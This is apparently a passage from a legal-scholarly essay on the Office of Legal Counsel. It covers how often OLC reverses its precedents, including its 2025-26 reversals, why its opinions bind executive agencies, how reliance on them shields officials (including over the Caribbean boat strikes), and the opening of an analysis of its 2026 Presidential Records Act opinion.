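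It is hard to tell a president's settled view of the Constitution from his wish for a particular result, as it is when he tells OLC which method of interpretation to use. He can avoid this difficulty by overruling OLC openly or letting the attorney general do so. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder rejected OLC's conclusion that a bill giving the District of Columbia a seat in the House of Representatives would be unconstitutional. Commentators accused him of politicizing the department, though a law blog post, *Politicizing Justice Department* (2009), argued that they should know better. Holder at least made it clear who had changed the government's position, and OLC's lawyers did not have to pretend that they had changed their minds. President Obama did something similar on interrogation by executive order, and *Withdrawal of Office of Legal Counsel Opinion* (Barron 2009) cited that order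 in withdrawing one of the earlier opinions.

### Morrison's count

Morrison also measured how often OLC reverses itself. For *Stare Decisis in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010), he collected all 1,191 publicly available opinions from January 1977, when President Carter took office, to January 2010, a year into Obama's presidency. According to Columbia Law School, he found that OLC rarely departed from its earlier opinions. Dehn accepts this finding and disputes only the conclusions Morrison drew from it.

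A low rate of reversal can mean that OLC respects precedent or that few of its questions had come up before. The Office of Legal Counsel's online list, *Opinions*, includes 1,201 opinions dated from 1977 to 2009, very close to Morrison's total. Of these, 517 come from the first six years, when OLC published as many as 98 opinions a year. It published fewer than 35 in most later years. The list contains only a few dozen opinions from before 1977, so lawyers in those six years had far fewer published OLC opinions to contradict than later lawyers did, although they also had the attorneys general's opinions.

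A fairer test would count only cases in which an earlier opinion had directly decided the question. If that was true of one opinion in five, and OLC departed from precedent in 2 percent of all its opinions, it would have done so in 10 percent of the cases where it had a precedent to follow or reject.

OLC can also change course without reversing an earlier opinion. Its lawyers can find that the facts of an old opinion were different, or not mention it. A new administration will also bring new questions, which its lawyers can answer in their own way. *Political Threads in Legal Tapestry*, a computational study of OLC opinions from 1934 to 2022, found significant differences between the language of Republican and Democratic administrations. In one of the sharpest differences, Republicans were more likely to use language associated with broad presidential authority. Differences in language do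 not prove differences in legal conclusions, and the two parties' officials may have asked different questions. But the study makes it harder to infer from a low reversal rate that a change of party has little effect on OLC's advice.

Unpublished opinions could make the true rate higher or lower than Morrison found. OLC follows precedent even more often if most of them apply settled law to routine questions, but it may do so less often if they include many aggressive opinions on national security. A count of reversals can also miss changes in OLC's position, as when OLC stopped relying on claims in its post-September 11 opinions about six years before there was any formal reversal to count. The gap in the record remained after Morrison's study. POGO found that OLC did not substantially change its secrecy practices under Obama.

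### The Solicitor General's old briefs

The Solicitor General has a similar problem when the government's position in an earlier Supreme Court case now looks wrong. Michael Dreeben worked in that office under fourteen permanent and acting Solicitors General. In *Stare Decisis in the Office of the Solicitor General* (Dreeben 2021), he recalls that its lawyers kept to past positions, with rare exceptions, and never asked whether they should. Some of his former bosses held this as a principle. Dreeben notes that Drew Days, who served under Clinton, thought he had a responsibility to maintain continuity in the law and could not "start from scratch".

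Dreeben thinks the presumption should be the opposite. If the Solicitor General concludes, after careful review, that an old position was wrong, the office should normally tell the Court. The Solicitor General exercises executive power, which, unlike judicial power, properly responds to elections. The office's briefs are also arguments that bind nobody, and the government's current view helps the justices more than one it no longer holds. Dreeben would still let the office keep an old position in special circumstances, as long as it told the Court about its doubts.

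Changing position can damage the office's credibility, though the damage is hard to predict. In its briefs during Obama's first term, the office did not acknowledge reversing any position taken in the Supreme Court. Several reversals followed in his second term, and the justices were annoyed. In one brief, the office explained that the secretary of labor had changed position "upon further reflection". Chief Justice Roberts called this "a little disingenuous", because the real change was that there was a new secretary. The office then made four major reversals in the first full Supreme Court term of Trump's first presidency. It won all four cases, and the justices said very little about the changes. One of several explanations Dreeben suggests is that the justices don't much mind a change of position if the government is candid about the reason.

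If the Solicitor General switches to a worse reading of a statute, an opponent will challenge it and the Supreme Court will decide. OLC's mistakes may go uncorrected, so keeping a wrong opinion and wrongly reversing a correct one are both more serious, and either mistake can last for decades. OLC therefore has at least as much reason as the Solicitor General to correct its errors, and more reason to explain each correction so that outsiders can check it.

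### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has reversed or withdrawn at least five published opinions since President Trump returned to office. *About the Office*, the web page where OLC announces new opinions, lists all five that made these changes.

| Date of new opinion | Subject | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Abolishing national monuments | Attorney general, 1938 |
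| July 2025 | Paying for travel to get an abortion | OLC, 2022 |
| December 2025 | Abortion services at Veterans Affairs | OLC, 2022 |
| February 2026 | Lawyers for prisoners sentenced to death | OLC, 2009 |
| September 2026 | State reporting duties under the 1996 welfare law | OLC, 1998 |

The monuments opinion overturned the oldest precedent, the attorney general's 1938 advice that the Antiquities Act lets a president create a national monument but not abolish one. OLC now concluded that a president may do both. The July opinion concerned the Hyde Amendment, which stops the health department from spending money on most abortions. In September 2022 OLC had concluded that the department could still pay to transport women seeking abortions, and less than three years later it reversed that conclusion. OLC had also advised in September 2022 that states could not punish Veterans Affairs staff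 for providing abortions that federal law authorized. In the December 2025 opinion, OLC considered the more basic question of whether Veterans Affairs had authority to provide them and decided that it did not.

The first two reversals came before OLC had a Senate-confirmed head. Gaiser was sworn in on August 4, 2025, according to the Federalist Society. Barron's 2010 memo does not require a confirmed head to decide whether to withdraw an opinion, although he could have made this part of an "appropriate process".

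#### A change in the law

The February 2026 opinion gives the clearest explanation. Federal law offers states faster federal review of death sentences if they give prisoners competent lawyers for their later appeals in state court. In 2009 OLC concluded that the attorney general could hold states to federal standards for those lawyers' competence, including adequate pay. It relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Someone then asked OLC to reconsider, and it concluded that its 2009 reading was "not the best reading" of the statute.

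The end of *Chevron* was a respectable reason for the change. Under *Chevron*, OLC could approve the attorney general's reading as permissible even if another was better, but afterward it had to choose the better one. OLC could therefore reverse its position without finding that the lawyers of 2009 had been wrong under the law at the time. Dreeben likewise separates changes that follow new court decisions from the question of what to do about a position that was wrong.

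But *Loper Bright* did not require the reversal. The Supreme Court left its own decisions based on *Chevron* in place, and said that reliance on *Chevron* was not by itself a special reason to overrule one. OLC treated the end of *Chevron* as reason enough to reconsider the question. It thus gave its 2009 opinion less protection than the Court gave its own precedents, which is close to what Dehn recommends.

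#### A different reading of "State"

The September 2026 opinion reinterpreted the word "State" in the 1996 welfare law. That law requires a "State" that takes part in certain federal welfare programs to regularly report people it knows are in the country unlawfully. In 1998 OLC advised that "State" meant only the state agencies that run the program in question. OLC has now withdrawn that advice and concluded that the word covers every agency within the state. On this reading, a state's motor vehicle department could have to report people even if it has nothing to do with welfare.

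OLC's published summary of the opinion gives only the new reading as its reason and mentions no new statute or court decision. Morrison and Dehn disagree about this kind of reversal. For Dehn, an honest finding that the 1998 lawyers misread the statute could be enough. Under a stronger form of stare decisis, OLC would also have to explain why the mistake was worth correcting after 28 years, during which state agencies outside the welfare system had no reason to set up reporting.

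#### Which way the reversals went

The five reversals do not fit the theory that OLC's precedents only expand executive power. The monuments opinion expanded the president's power, but the two abortion opinions took away permission that OLC had given federal departments, and the February opinion took a power away from the attorney general. The five have party more clearly in common, since all the earlier opinions came from Democratic administrations and several of the new ones helped the Trump administration's policies on abortion, immigration and the death penalty. My hypothetical in which officials ask OLC to reconsider only its restrictive opinions was therefore too simple, because a new administration may also want to stop its successors, or its own departments, from doing things it opposes.

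#### Comparing the rates

By early November 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's online list had 41 opinions for 2025 and 2026, including two from President Biden's last week in office. Five reversals out of the remaining 39 opinions is about 13 percent. At that rate, Morrison's 1,191 opinions would have included about 150 reversals, probably too many for him to call them rare.

The comparison is rough. The recent count includes only opinions that plainly replaced an earlier position. Counting opinions that departed from precedent less openly would raise it. The count leaves out, for example, the April 2026 opinion on the Presidential Records Act, because OLC's summary does not withdraw any earlier opinion. On the other hand, OLC published far more opinions a year around 1980 than it does now. If it has stopped publishing routine opinions but still publishes most reversals, the share of reversals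 will rise even if OLC treats precedent as it did before.

A comparison with the previous administration avoids some of these problems. By late January 2022, a year after Biden took office, OLC had revised three opinions, according to the Revolving Door Project (2022), a group that monitors executive branch appointees. All three dated from Trump's first term and concerned his tax returns, prisoners sent home during the pandemic, and the Equal Rights Amendment. In the first year of Trump's second term, OLC also reversed three opinions, on monuments, abortion travel, and Veterans Affairs. It published about fifteen opinions in each of those years. On this evidence, the recent pace of reversals began before Trump's return, and an OLC opinion on a politically contested question may not last long after the White House changes parties.

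## Why and how far its opinions bind agencies

Executive agencies generally follow an OLC opinion until OLC reverses it, even if they argued for the opposite answer. Hardly anyone disputes that they should. Clarke and Epps quote OLC's memos, the Justice Department's briefs, federal judges, senators and newspapers, all describing the opinions as binding or controlling. The law that makes them binding is much harder to find, and the practice is younger than most lawyers assume.

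### What "binding" means

An OLC opinion binds every executive official below the president. In their official work, they must act as though its answer to the legal question is correct, even if they think it is wrong. This duty lasts until OLC withdraws the opinion, the attorney general or the president overrules it, or a court decides the question differently. The opinion binds them only on the law, so an agency told that it may do something can still decide not to.

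The consequences for an official who disobeys are less clear. Unlike a judge, OLC can't punish people who defy it, so it relies on others to enforce its answers. The official's superiors can discipline or dismiss her. The Justice Department, which conducts most of the government's litigation, could decline to defend an agency that had acted against OLC's advice. The official would also lose the protection from prosecution that OLC's approval can provide. These are usually good reasons to comply, but agencies don't always do so. The EEOC kept claiming the power to impose monetary sanctions for two decades after OLC ruled against it.

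Suppose OLC signs an opinion that the Commerce Department may not use money left over from a fisheries program to repair its headquarters. Even if the secretary of commerce thinks OLC has misread the statute, she still may not spend the money on repairs.

The president may disagree with OLC and tell the secretary to go ahead. His reading of the statute then replaces OLC's within the executive branch, much as President Obama's did on Libya in 2011. The spending would still be unlawful if OLC was right.

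A court that hears a case about the money will decide the question for itself. In *Smith v. Jackson* (1918), the Supreme Court said that an auditor who had refused to carry out a law should have deferred, despite any doubts, first to the attorney general's ruling and then, "beyond all possible question", to the courts' judgments.

The fisheries opinion stays in force when a new president takes office, and agencies must follow it unless OLC withdraws it. The new president's appointees at OLC can do that as soon as they start, so the opinion binds the new administration only as long as the administration chooses to keep it.

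Now suppose that OLC never signed an opinion, and one of its lawyers instead emailed the answer to the department's budget officer. The Justice Department has told a court that OLC's view is "typically authoritative" within the executive branch even when OLC gives it only as informal advice. The budget officer should therefore treat the email as settling the question. But she has less information than the reader of a signed opinion, because the email may not explain which facts the answer depends on and she cannot tell whether anyone else at OLC checked it.

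Independent agencies are the hardest case. Statutes let the president remove their heads only for cause, and for decades OLC's opinions bound these agencies only if they agreed to be bound. That position has changed twice since the start of 2025.

### How the binding opinion developed

Clarke and Epps argue that the executive branch gradually invented the binding opinion, and that neither Congress nor the Constitution supplied it. (Clarke worked at OLC from 2017 to 2023.) Their evidence starts with the Judiciary Act of 1789, which told the attorney general to give "his advice and opinion upon questions of law". Dictionaries of the period generally define an opinion as a belief or sentiment. Some also offer "judgment", which can mean either a personal view or a binding ruling.

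The Constitution also uses the word "opinion" when it lets the president require written opinions from the heads of the executive departments. Nobody has read that clause to make one department head's opinion binding on the others. Clarke and Epps think the 1789 act simply gave the attorney general a similar duty, on a subject that concerned the whole government. They also point to section 513 of Title 28, under which the military departments send certain questions to the attorney general "for disposition". That phrase suggests a power to decide, and Congress did not use it in the sections on advice to the president and other departments.

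The first attorneys general also wrote like advisers. Their opinions were personal letters to cabinet members, often about a single case. In 1792 Edmund Randolph answered a question about the arrest of the Dutch ambassador's servant with phrases such as "Perhaps it might be expedient". In 1798 Charles Lee told the secretary of war that he did "not think it reasonable" to withhold some land certificates, and suggested issuing them. According to *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, President Washington heard different views on whether his Neutrality Proclamation of 1793 was legal from three advisers: Attorney General Randolph, Alexander Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson.

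The tone changed in the 1840s, when attorneys general began to write that they or their predecessors had "held" something, as a court does. In 1849 Reverdy Johnson declared that a question about senators' travel allowances was no longer open to dispute, because an attorney general's 1841 opinion had "adjudicated" it. In 1850 John Crittenden sometimes gave only his conclusion, explaining that he was too busy to write out his reasons.

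But attorneys general still disagreed about how much authority they had. In 1882 President Arthur noticed that some subordinates in the Interior Department seemed reluctant to act on an earlier opinion by an acting attorney general. He asked Attorney General Benjamin Brewster whether the department should carry it out. Brewster replied that his duty ended once he had given an opinion, "which is advisory only", and that he had no control over what the department's head did with it. He said the matter was wholly the department's to decide.

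Other attorneys general declined to answer some questions at all. In 1911 the secretary of the interior asked George Wickersham whether certain land outside the reservations was "Indian country" under a federal statute. Wickersham called the question "essentially judicial in character" and said it would be improper for him to give an official opinion. OLC now regularly answers such questions. In 2018, for example, it advised on the meaning of "Indian country" in an opinion about the Yakama reservation.

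Clarke and Epps date the change to the First World War. In 1918 President Wilson ordered that any ruling by the attorney general on a question of law "shall be treated as binding" upon the departments and agencies it concerned. The order is the clearest early statement of the modern rule, but it was a wartime measure, and scholars are unsure whether Wilson meant it to lapse when the underlying statute expired. In 1934 an attorney general wrote that the executive branch "should" respect and follow such opinions.

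President Carter's Executive Order 12146, issued in 1979, is still in effect. It requires agencies whose heads serve at the president's pleasure to take legal disputes with each other to the attorney general before going to court, unless a statute gives the decision to someone else. Other agencies are only "encouraged" to do so. These provisions cover disputes between agencies, so they do not explain why a department must follow an OLC opinion on a question that no agencies are disputing. They also do not expressly make the attorney general's answer binding, though requiring agencies to submit a dispute would make little sense if they could ignore the result.

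The textual part of this argument is convincing. "Advice and opinion" would have been a strange phrase for Congress to use in 1789 if it had wanted the attorney general to issue binding rulings. The early letters are weaker evidence because they show how attorneys general wrote but not how cabinet members responded. Even if the letters only made polite suggestions, a secretary of war who always followed them would have been treating them as binding.

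### Long practice and the president's authority

Randolph Moss, Clinton's last head of OLC, had given more weight to that practice. In a 2000 article that Clarke and Epps quote, he acknowledged that lawyers had debated for almost two hundred years whether the opinions were legally binding and that the question remained "somewhat unsettled". He thought the government had managed without a conclusive answer because agencies treated the opinions as binding in practice.

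Clarke and Epps cite the events of 1882 against Moss, since officials at the Interior Department evidently did not treat that opinion as binding. One department's reluctance is weak evidence against a general claim about two centuries, and President Arthur found it unusual enough to ask about. Brewster's answer is stronger evidence against Moss's account, because as attorney general he would presumably have known if agencies had always understood the opinions to be binding.

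The president's authority is a better defense of the convention than history is. If his interpretation of the law binds the officials under him, and he has left the interpreting to the attorney general and OLC, then agencies must follow OLC. This argument hardly depends on the wording of the 1789 act. Even Brewster's reply is consistent with the argument, because he denied only that the attorney general could control the Interior Department, not that the president could.

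The weakest point in this argument is the delegation. Wilson and Carter each delegated some of this authority in writing, but for most of the country's history the delegation rested on custom. The evidence for it is that presidents knew agencies were following the attorney general and did not object. Inferring delegation from this is reasonable for recent presidents, who have all relied on OLC, but much less so for President Arthur, whose own attorney general told him the opinions were advisory.

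The president's power to bind his officials can also be challenged when Congress gives a decision to a particular officer, for instance by providing that the secretary of the interior "shall determine" who owns a piece of land. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the president may make such a decision himself or may only dismiss a secretary who decides badly. If he may only dismiss the secretary, he has no power to make the decision and so cannot give that power to OLC. Carter's exception for disputes that a statute assigns elsewhere avoids part of this problem.

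Clarke and Epps suggest two other reasons why agencies came to accept the convention. The first is that someone has to keep the government's legal positions consistent. The Justice Department already supervises nearly all of the government's litigation, and an agency would create an awkward situation if it adopted a reading of a statute that the department then had to reject in court. The second reason, which may also be true, is that the department, like many bureaucracies, wanted more power.

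The convention that OLC opinions bind agencies probably rests on the president's authority and on a habit that suits most of the people involved. Congress did not create it, so presidents can revise it without asking Congress.

### From binding opinions to controlling advice

In the 2005 memo, Bradbury wrote that OLC's "opinions are controlling" on questions of law within the executive branch. In the 2010 memo, Barron wrote instead that the office's core function was to provide "controlling advice", and called formal written opinions one important form of it. Clarke and Epps regard this as a significant expansion. Under the newer wording, OLC can settle a question for the whole executive branch without writing an opinion.

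The department has some legal support for this. Section 511 of Title 28 requires the attorney general to give the president "advice and opinion", which suggests that advice and opinions are different, and the regulation on OLC's duties mentions informal opinions and legal advice to agencies. But section 512, which covers questions from department heads, mentions only an "opinion", and none of these provisions makes advice controlling.

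Officials may prefer informal advice because it leaves less of a written record. Clarke and Epps cite a 2015 *Politico* report in which an official said that worries about the Freedom of Information Act were reducing requests for formal opinions. If that is right, efforts to make OLC publish more of its opinions may have pushed some of its work into emails and phone calls, which outsiders are even less likely to see.

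OLC's advice by telephone can now have the same authority as a signed opinion, even though it doesn't go through Barron's procedures for signed opinions. Clarke and Epps know of no guidance on what counts as informal advice or on how OLC should produce and distribute it.

Informal advice is also easy to misapply. Suppose OLC's email about the fisheries money relied on an unusual phrase in that year's spending law. Six months later, a lawyer at the Interior Department hears that "OLC says you can't use leftover program money for repairs" and tells her department to cancel some repairs. The phrase does not appear in the law that governs Interior's money, so she has followed a rule OLC never adopted. With a signed opinion, she could have read the reasons and noticed the difference.

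One solution would be to make informal advice binding only on the agency that asked for it, and only on the facts that agency described. An official with an urgent question would still get an answer that her agency had to follow. Anyone else who wanted to rely on the answer would have to ask OLC whether it applied to them, giving the office a chance to correct it or write it up properly.

### Independent agencies and Executive Order 14215

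The argument from presidential authority was always weaker for independent agencies. A president could tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) what he thought a statute meant, but the law let him remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Disagreeing with him about a statute was a doubtful ground for removal under that standard.

OLC dealt with this through Bradbury's 2005 memo, which required an independent agency to agree in writing to be bound by an opinion before OLC would provide it. Clarke and Epps call the arrangement "quasi-contractual". Without such a promise, an agency could treat OLC like an outside law firm, using its opinion if the answer was convenient and ignoring it otherwise.

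The agreement was an odd sort of contract because OLC could hardly have sued an agency that broke it. But the agency would have damaged its relations with the Justice Department, and OLC might have refused its next request. The agreement also covered only the question the agency had asked. Clarke and Epps cite a long 1996 OLC opinion on the separation of powers between the president and Congress. They see nothing in Carter's order that would make that opinion binding on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an independent agency that insures bank deposits.

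Executive Order 14215, which President Trump issued in February 2025, requires compliance instead of relying on agencies' consent. A passage quoted in *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* makes the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees acting officially may not present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, without permission from the president or written permission from the attorney general.

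For ordinary departments, the rule mostly put existing practice in writing. Goldsmith considers it consistent with the traditional view that the attorney general interprets the law for the executive branch, subject to correction by the president. But it goes well beyond Carter's order. It applies even without a dispute between agencies or a request for an opinion, and it covers independent agencies that never agreed to it. It also emphasizes the president's "supervision and control" of the attorney general's interpretations, which suggested to Goldsmith that the president intended to take an active part in them.

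The passage bars employees from presenting a contrary reading as the government's position, but it does not clearly bar an FTC lawyer from writing to OLC to explain why an opinion is wrong. It also does not mention OLC. A signed OLC opinion presumably counts as the attorney general's, since OLC writes under authority delegated by the attorney general, and Clarke and Epps regard the difference between the two kinds of opinion as largely a formality. An email from an OLC lawyer is less obviously an opinion of the attorney general, though under the older custom it could still be controlling.

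A president can order independent commissioners to follow the attorney general, but an order could not repeal the statutes that protected their jobs. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025, telling her only that keeping her on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A lower court ruled for Slaughter under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect officials like her. The Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that if anything more was left of *Humphrey's*, "we overrule it". The ruling could affect about two dozen agencies (Schonfeld, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent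 agencies*, 2026).

The same disagreement at three different dates shows the effect. Suppose the FTC thinks a consumer statute covers a certain type of contract, but OLC has advised the Commerce Department that the statute does not.

- In 2010 the FTC could keep to its own reading. It had not asked OLC for an opinion or promised to follow one, Carter's order only encouraged it to submit the dispute, and the president could not easily dismiss its members for being stubborn.
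- In the spring of 2025, Executive Order 14215 told the commissioners to give way. They could reply that Congress had protected them from removal for exactly this kind of disagreement, and the law as it then stood gave them a respectable argument.
- By late 2026 the president could dismiss them the same day without giving a reason.

The written agreements have therefore lost most of their purpose at these agencies. Carter's distinction has also largely disappeared, since commissioners whom the president can remove at will seem to be, in substance, agency heads who serve at his pleasure. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court did not extend its ruling to the Fed's board members (World Socialist Web Site, *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies*, 2026). A Fed governor who rejects OLC's reading of a banking statute still has some protection that an FTC commissioner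 has lost.

The power to dismiss a commissioner does not prove that she has a legal duty to obey. She could still believe that Congress gave the decision to her agency, issue the rule and accept being fired for it. A court would then decide whether the rule was lawful. But presidents can now much more easily choose commissioners who would not do this, so the question may seldom come up.

### How an opinion protects the people who follow it

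An opinion can protect the officials who relied on it even after the administration that requested it has left office. John Rizzo, a former general counsel of the CIA, called OLC's interrogation opinions a "golden shield" for the agency and its people. In August 2002, on the same day it gave Gonzales its memo on torture, OLC sent Rizzo a classified memo approving specific methods for use on a particular prisoner.

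In *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, published in Executive Functions, Goldsmith compares the protection to a pardon given in advance. Its main legal basis is the doctrine of entrapment by estoppel. Misunderstanding the law is ordinarily not a defense, but Wendel, in *Golden Shields*, describes this doctrine as an exception for someone who reasonably relied on a legal opinion that the conduct was lawful.

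Suppose a customs officer authorized to advise on permits assures an importer in writing that she doesn't need one for a shipment. The government then prosecutes her for importing it without a permit. Convicting her would be unfair even if the officer was wrong, because the government told her she could do it. Courts treat this as a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. An official who relies on OLC has a similar claim, and perhaps a better one, since the executive branch requires him to treat OLC's answer as correct.

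The argument extends even to presidents. In 2024, Michael Dreeben, representing the special counsel who prosecuted Trump, argued before the Supreme Court that former presidents did not need immunity from prosecution. One reason he gave was that prosecuting a president who had acted on the attorney general's advice would already raise a due process problem. He mentioned a possible exception if the advice was itself part of a criminal conspiracy, but did not think this was realistic.

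The Justice Department also has practical reasons not to bring such cases. Eric Holder condemned the CIA's interrogation program before he became attorney general and called for a "reckoning". When he later ordered an investigation, he promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted "in good faith and within the scope of the legal guidance" from OLC. Holder did not explain why, but Goldsmith thinks it was partly because officials will stop trusting all OLC opinions, even sound ones, if one administration prosecutes people for relying on the last one's. Officials would then have less reason to ask for legal advice before acting.

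This restraint between administrations protects officials more widely than due process does, because it can keep a doubtful opinion from reaching a court. A serious drawback is that the lawyers of successive administrations in effect agree not to enforce some criminal laws against each other's officials, and the people those officials harmed have no say.

Goldsmith doubts that the restraint will survive Trump's second term in the same form. He thinks this administration cares little about what happens after it leaves office, and a later one may care as little. He expects Trump to anticipate this and pardon many officials, perhaps thousands, before he leaves office. A pardon would be more reliable than an OLC opinion because a court would not ask whether the official's reliance was reasonable.

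### Price on the limits of reliance

In *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation*, Price, who worked at OLC from 2009 to 2012, asks how far reliance on OLC's advice should protect officials when OLC has advised that a statute does not apply for constitutional reasons. Price rejects both the view that reliance always protects an official and the view that it never does. Protecting officials encourages them to seek legal advice, but it also gives them a reason to corrupt that advice, because a lawyer persuaded to approve a crime can shield everyone who commits it.

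He thinks a court should weigh three principles. The first is fairness to the official. The second, which he calls the antisuspending principle, is that the executive may not suspend laws Congress has passed. The third is that each branch has some authority to interpret the Constitution for itself, so a court should sometimes protect an official who relied on the executive branch's interpretation even if the court disagrees with it.

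Fairness alone is not enough. Suppose Congress makes it a crime to sell weapons to a certain country. The president wants to sell them anyway, and OLC writes a two-page opinion saying that the ban violates his powers over foreign affairs. If the opinion protects everyone involved from prosecution, the ban has no criminal force until OLC withdraws it, and one office has suspended a law that two branches of government passed. Goldsmith had a similar worry about Trump's order on TikTok in early 2025, which told the attorney general not to enforce a law against the app and to inform private companies that they could ignore it. Goldsmith noted that the Supreme Court had ruled in 1838 that presidents have no general power of this kind.

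Price would adjust the defense according to what the official relied on and who brought the case.

| What the official relied on | If the government brings a criminal or civil enforcement case | If a private person sues for damages |
|---|---|---|
| A signed opinion of OLC or the attorney general | A defense if the opinion's conclusions were objectively reasonable | No special defense |
| Any other executive directive, such as a presidential signing statement | A defense only if it closely matched past OLC or attorney general opinions, or if the court thinks it was correct | No special defense |

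He gives signed opinions more weight because the office and its process for writing them are designed to take the law seriously. He compares this to *Chevron*, under which courts deferred more when the right agency had reached its reading through a careful process. The end of *Chevron* makes the comparison less useful, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

If courts adopted these rules, informal advice would bind officials as firmly as a signed opinion but protect them less. The budget officer with an email from OLC must follow it, but if following it turns out to be a crime, she would probably fall in the second row. An official about to do something legally risky therefore has a strong reason to insist on a signed opinion.

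The main objection to Price's approach is that it places the risk of a bad opinion on people who cannot judge it. A CIA interrogator in 2002 was not a constitutional lawyer, and he may never have seen the memo that approved his methods. Under Price's rule he would lose his defense if a court found the memo's conclusions unreasonable, and OLC's own statement in 2009 that some of its claims were "not sustainable" would not help him. The reply is that without some limit, OLC could protect any crime by issuing an opinion that approved it. The limit also gives senior officials and their lawyers, who can read the opinion, a reason to ask whether it is sound before they pass on the order.

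Price's standard for the official is easier to meet than the best-view standard for OLC's lawyers. A lawyer fails at her job if she gives the president a reading that is reasonable but not the best, yet the people who rely on that reading should not go to prison for doing so.

### The opinion on the boat strikes

The most important current test of the golden shield is OLC's classified opinion on the legality of American military strikes on boats that the government suspected of carrying drugs. The military began destroying the boats in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025, and later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. By the following September the strikes had killed 234 people, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*.

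The dates here come from a court order, *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer 2026). Trump authorized military force against certain foreign criminal groups on July 25, 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the strikes on August 5. OLC issued its opinion on September 5, three days after the first strike. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes* cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration had sought the opinion in July, so OLC may well have answered informally before September. But nobody who took part in the first strike could have relied on the signed opinion. If Price is right about unsigned advice, the participants in that strike have a weaker defense than those who took part in later ones.

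Nearly everything known about the opinion's contents comes from anonymous officials. Reuters' *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops* cites three sources who said the opinion makes clear that personnel involved in the strikes are immune from prosecution. The *Post* reported that the immunity statement was part of a document of nearly fifty pages. Officials familiar with the opinion told The Intercept (2025) that its legal theory differs from the administration's public justification for the strikes, so the public may have been debating the wrong argument.

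A Justice Department spokesperson told Reuters that the strikes were consistent with the laws of armed conflict, that the orders were therefore lawful, and that nobody can be prosecuted for following a lawful order. This is true if the strikes were lawful, but then the people who carried them out don't need legal protection. The statement leaves open the important question of what happens to them if the strikes were unlawful.

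Martin Lederman, a former OLC lawyer, argues that the president had no constitutional authority to order the strikes and that they violated the ban on assassination and the criminal laws against murder. Military personnel must obey their superiors unless an order is patently illegal, and the Navy's handbook gives an order to murder a civilian as an example. An officer who hears both arguments is in a difficult position. Goldsmith writes in Executive Functions that OLC's approval removes the difficulty and protects everyone who relies on it.

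It also makes a refusal harder to justify. An officer would have to argue that the order was obviously illegal even though the office that interprets the law for the executive branch had approved the operation. He might have asked a senior military lawyer for a second opinion, but Hegseth had fired the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025, saying he wanted lawyers who did not "exist to attempt to be roadblocks".

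Others think the protection is less certain. Experts told The Independent's *'Just following orders'?* that it might not hold under a later administration or before judges who found the strikes illegal. Maurer (2026), a retired judge advocate who regards the strikes as illegal, has already considered how a future administration could decide whom to prosecute, in *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*. If prosecutors brought such prosecutions, they would abandon the restraint that Holder showed in 2009, and courts might finally have to decide how much protection an OLC opinion gives.

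A court that applied Price's test would ask whether the opinion's conclusions were objectively reasonable. Outsiders cannot yet judge that because the government has kept the opinion secret. Some members of Congress who were allowed to see it have criticized its reasoning.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted it as "working law", meaning the rules an agency applies. ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Defense Department had treated the opinion "as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". The government therefore could not withhold it as internal deliberation or as confidential legal advice. This is consistent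 with a 2025 ruling by the appeals court in Washington that an agency adopts an OLC opinion by acting on it, not by promising in advance to follow it. Engelmayer had unusually good evidence of how the agency had used a still-secret opinion, because so many officials had discussed it in public.

The government may still win on another ground. Engelmayer held that the opinion was originally protected as a communication with the president, but that the government would lose this protection if it had shared the opinion beyond the president's close advisers for any purpose except helping him decide. He ordered the government to tell him, privately if it wished, who had seen the opinion and why. The government asked him to reconsider, but he refused on October 27, calling its arguments "baseless". He had received the opinion by then, but it was still not public.

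The administration wants both to keep the opinion secret and to protect the crews and drone operators, and these aims are in some tension. To keep the opinion secret, it says that only a limited number of senior defense and military officials, or their lawyers, have had access to the Pentagon's copy. Showing that the crews and operators relied on the opinion would help protect them, but most of them have probably never read it. They might argue that it was enough for a commander to tell them that the Justice Department had approved the strikes. A court could accept that, since soldiers cannot research the law before every mission. But the more people the assurance passes through before it reaches a soldier, the harder it is to establish exactly what he relied on and whether OLC had approved the particular strike he carried out.

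## Two opinions of 2026 checked against the norms

On April 1, 2026, OLC told White House Counsel David Warrington that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that the president could stop following it. Within two months, former OLC lawyers had criticized the opinion, the Justice Department had defended it in court, and a federal judge had ruled against it. Outsiders rarely have this much material for judging whether OLC followed its own norms. A second opinion, from August, drew less argument but is a clearer test of the rule against answering abstract questions.

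### The case against the Presidential Records Act

The 1978 act makes the official records of the president, the vice president and their staffs the property of the United States. A sitting president controls his records but must preserve them. He may destroy worthless ones only after getting the written views of the Archivist, who runs the National Archives. The Archivist takes over the records when the president leaves office. The public can generally request them after five years, though the president can close some categories for up to twelve. Claims of executive privilege can keep a record closed longer.

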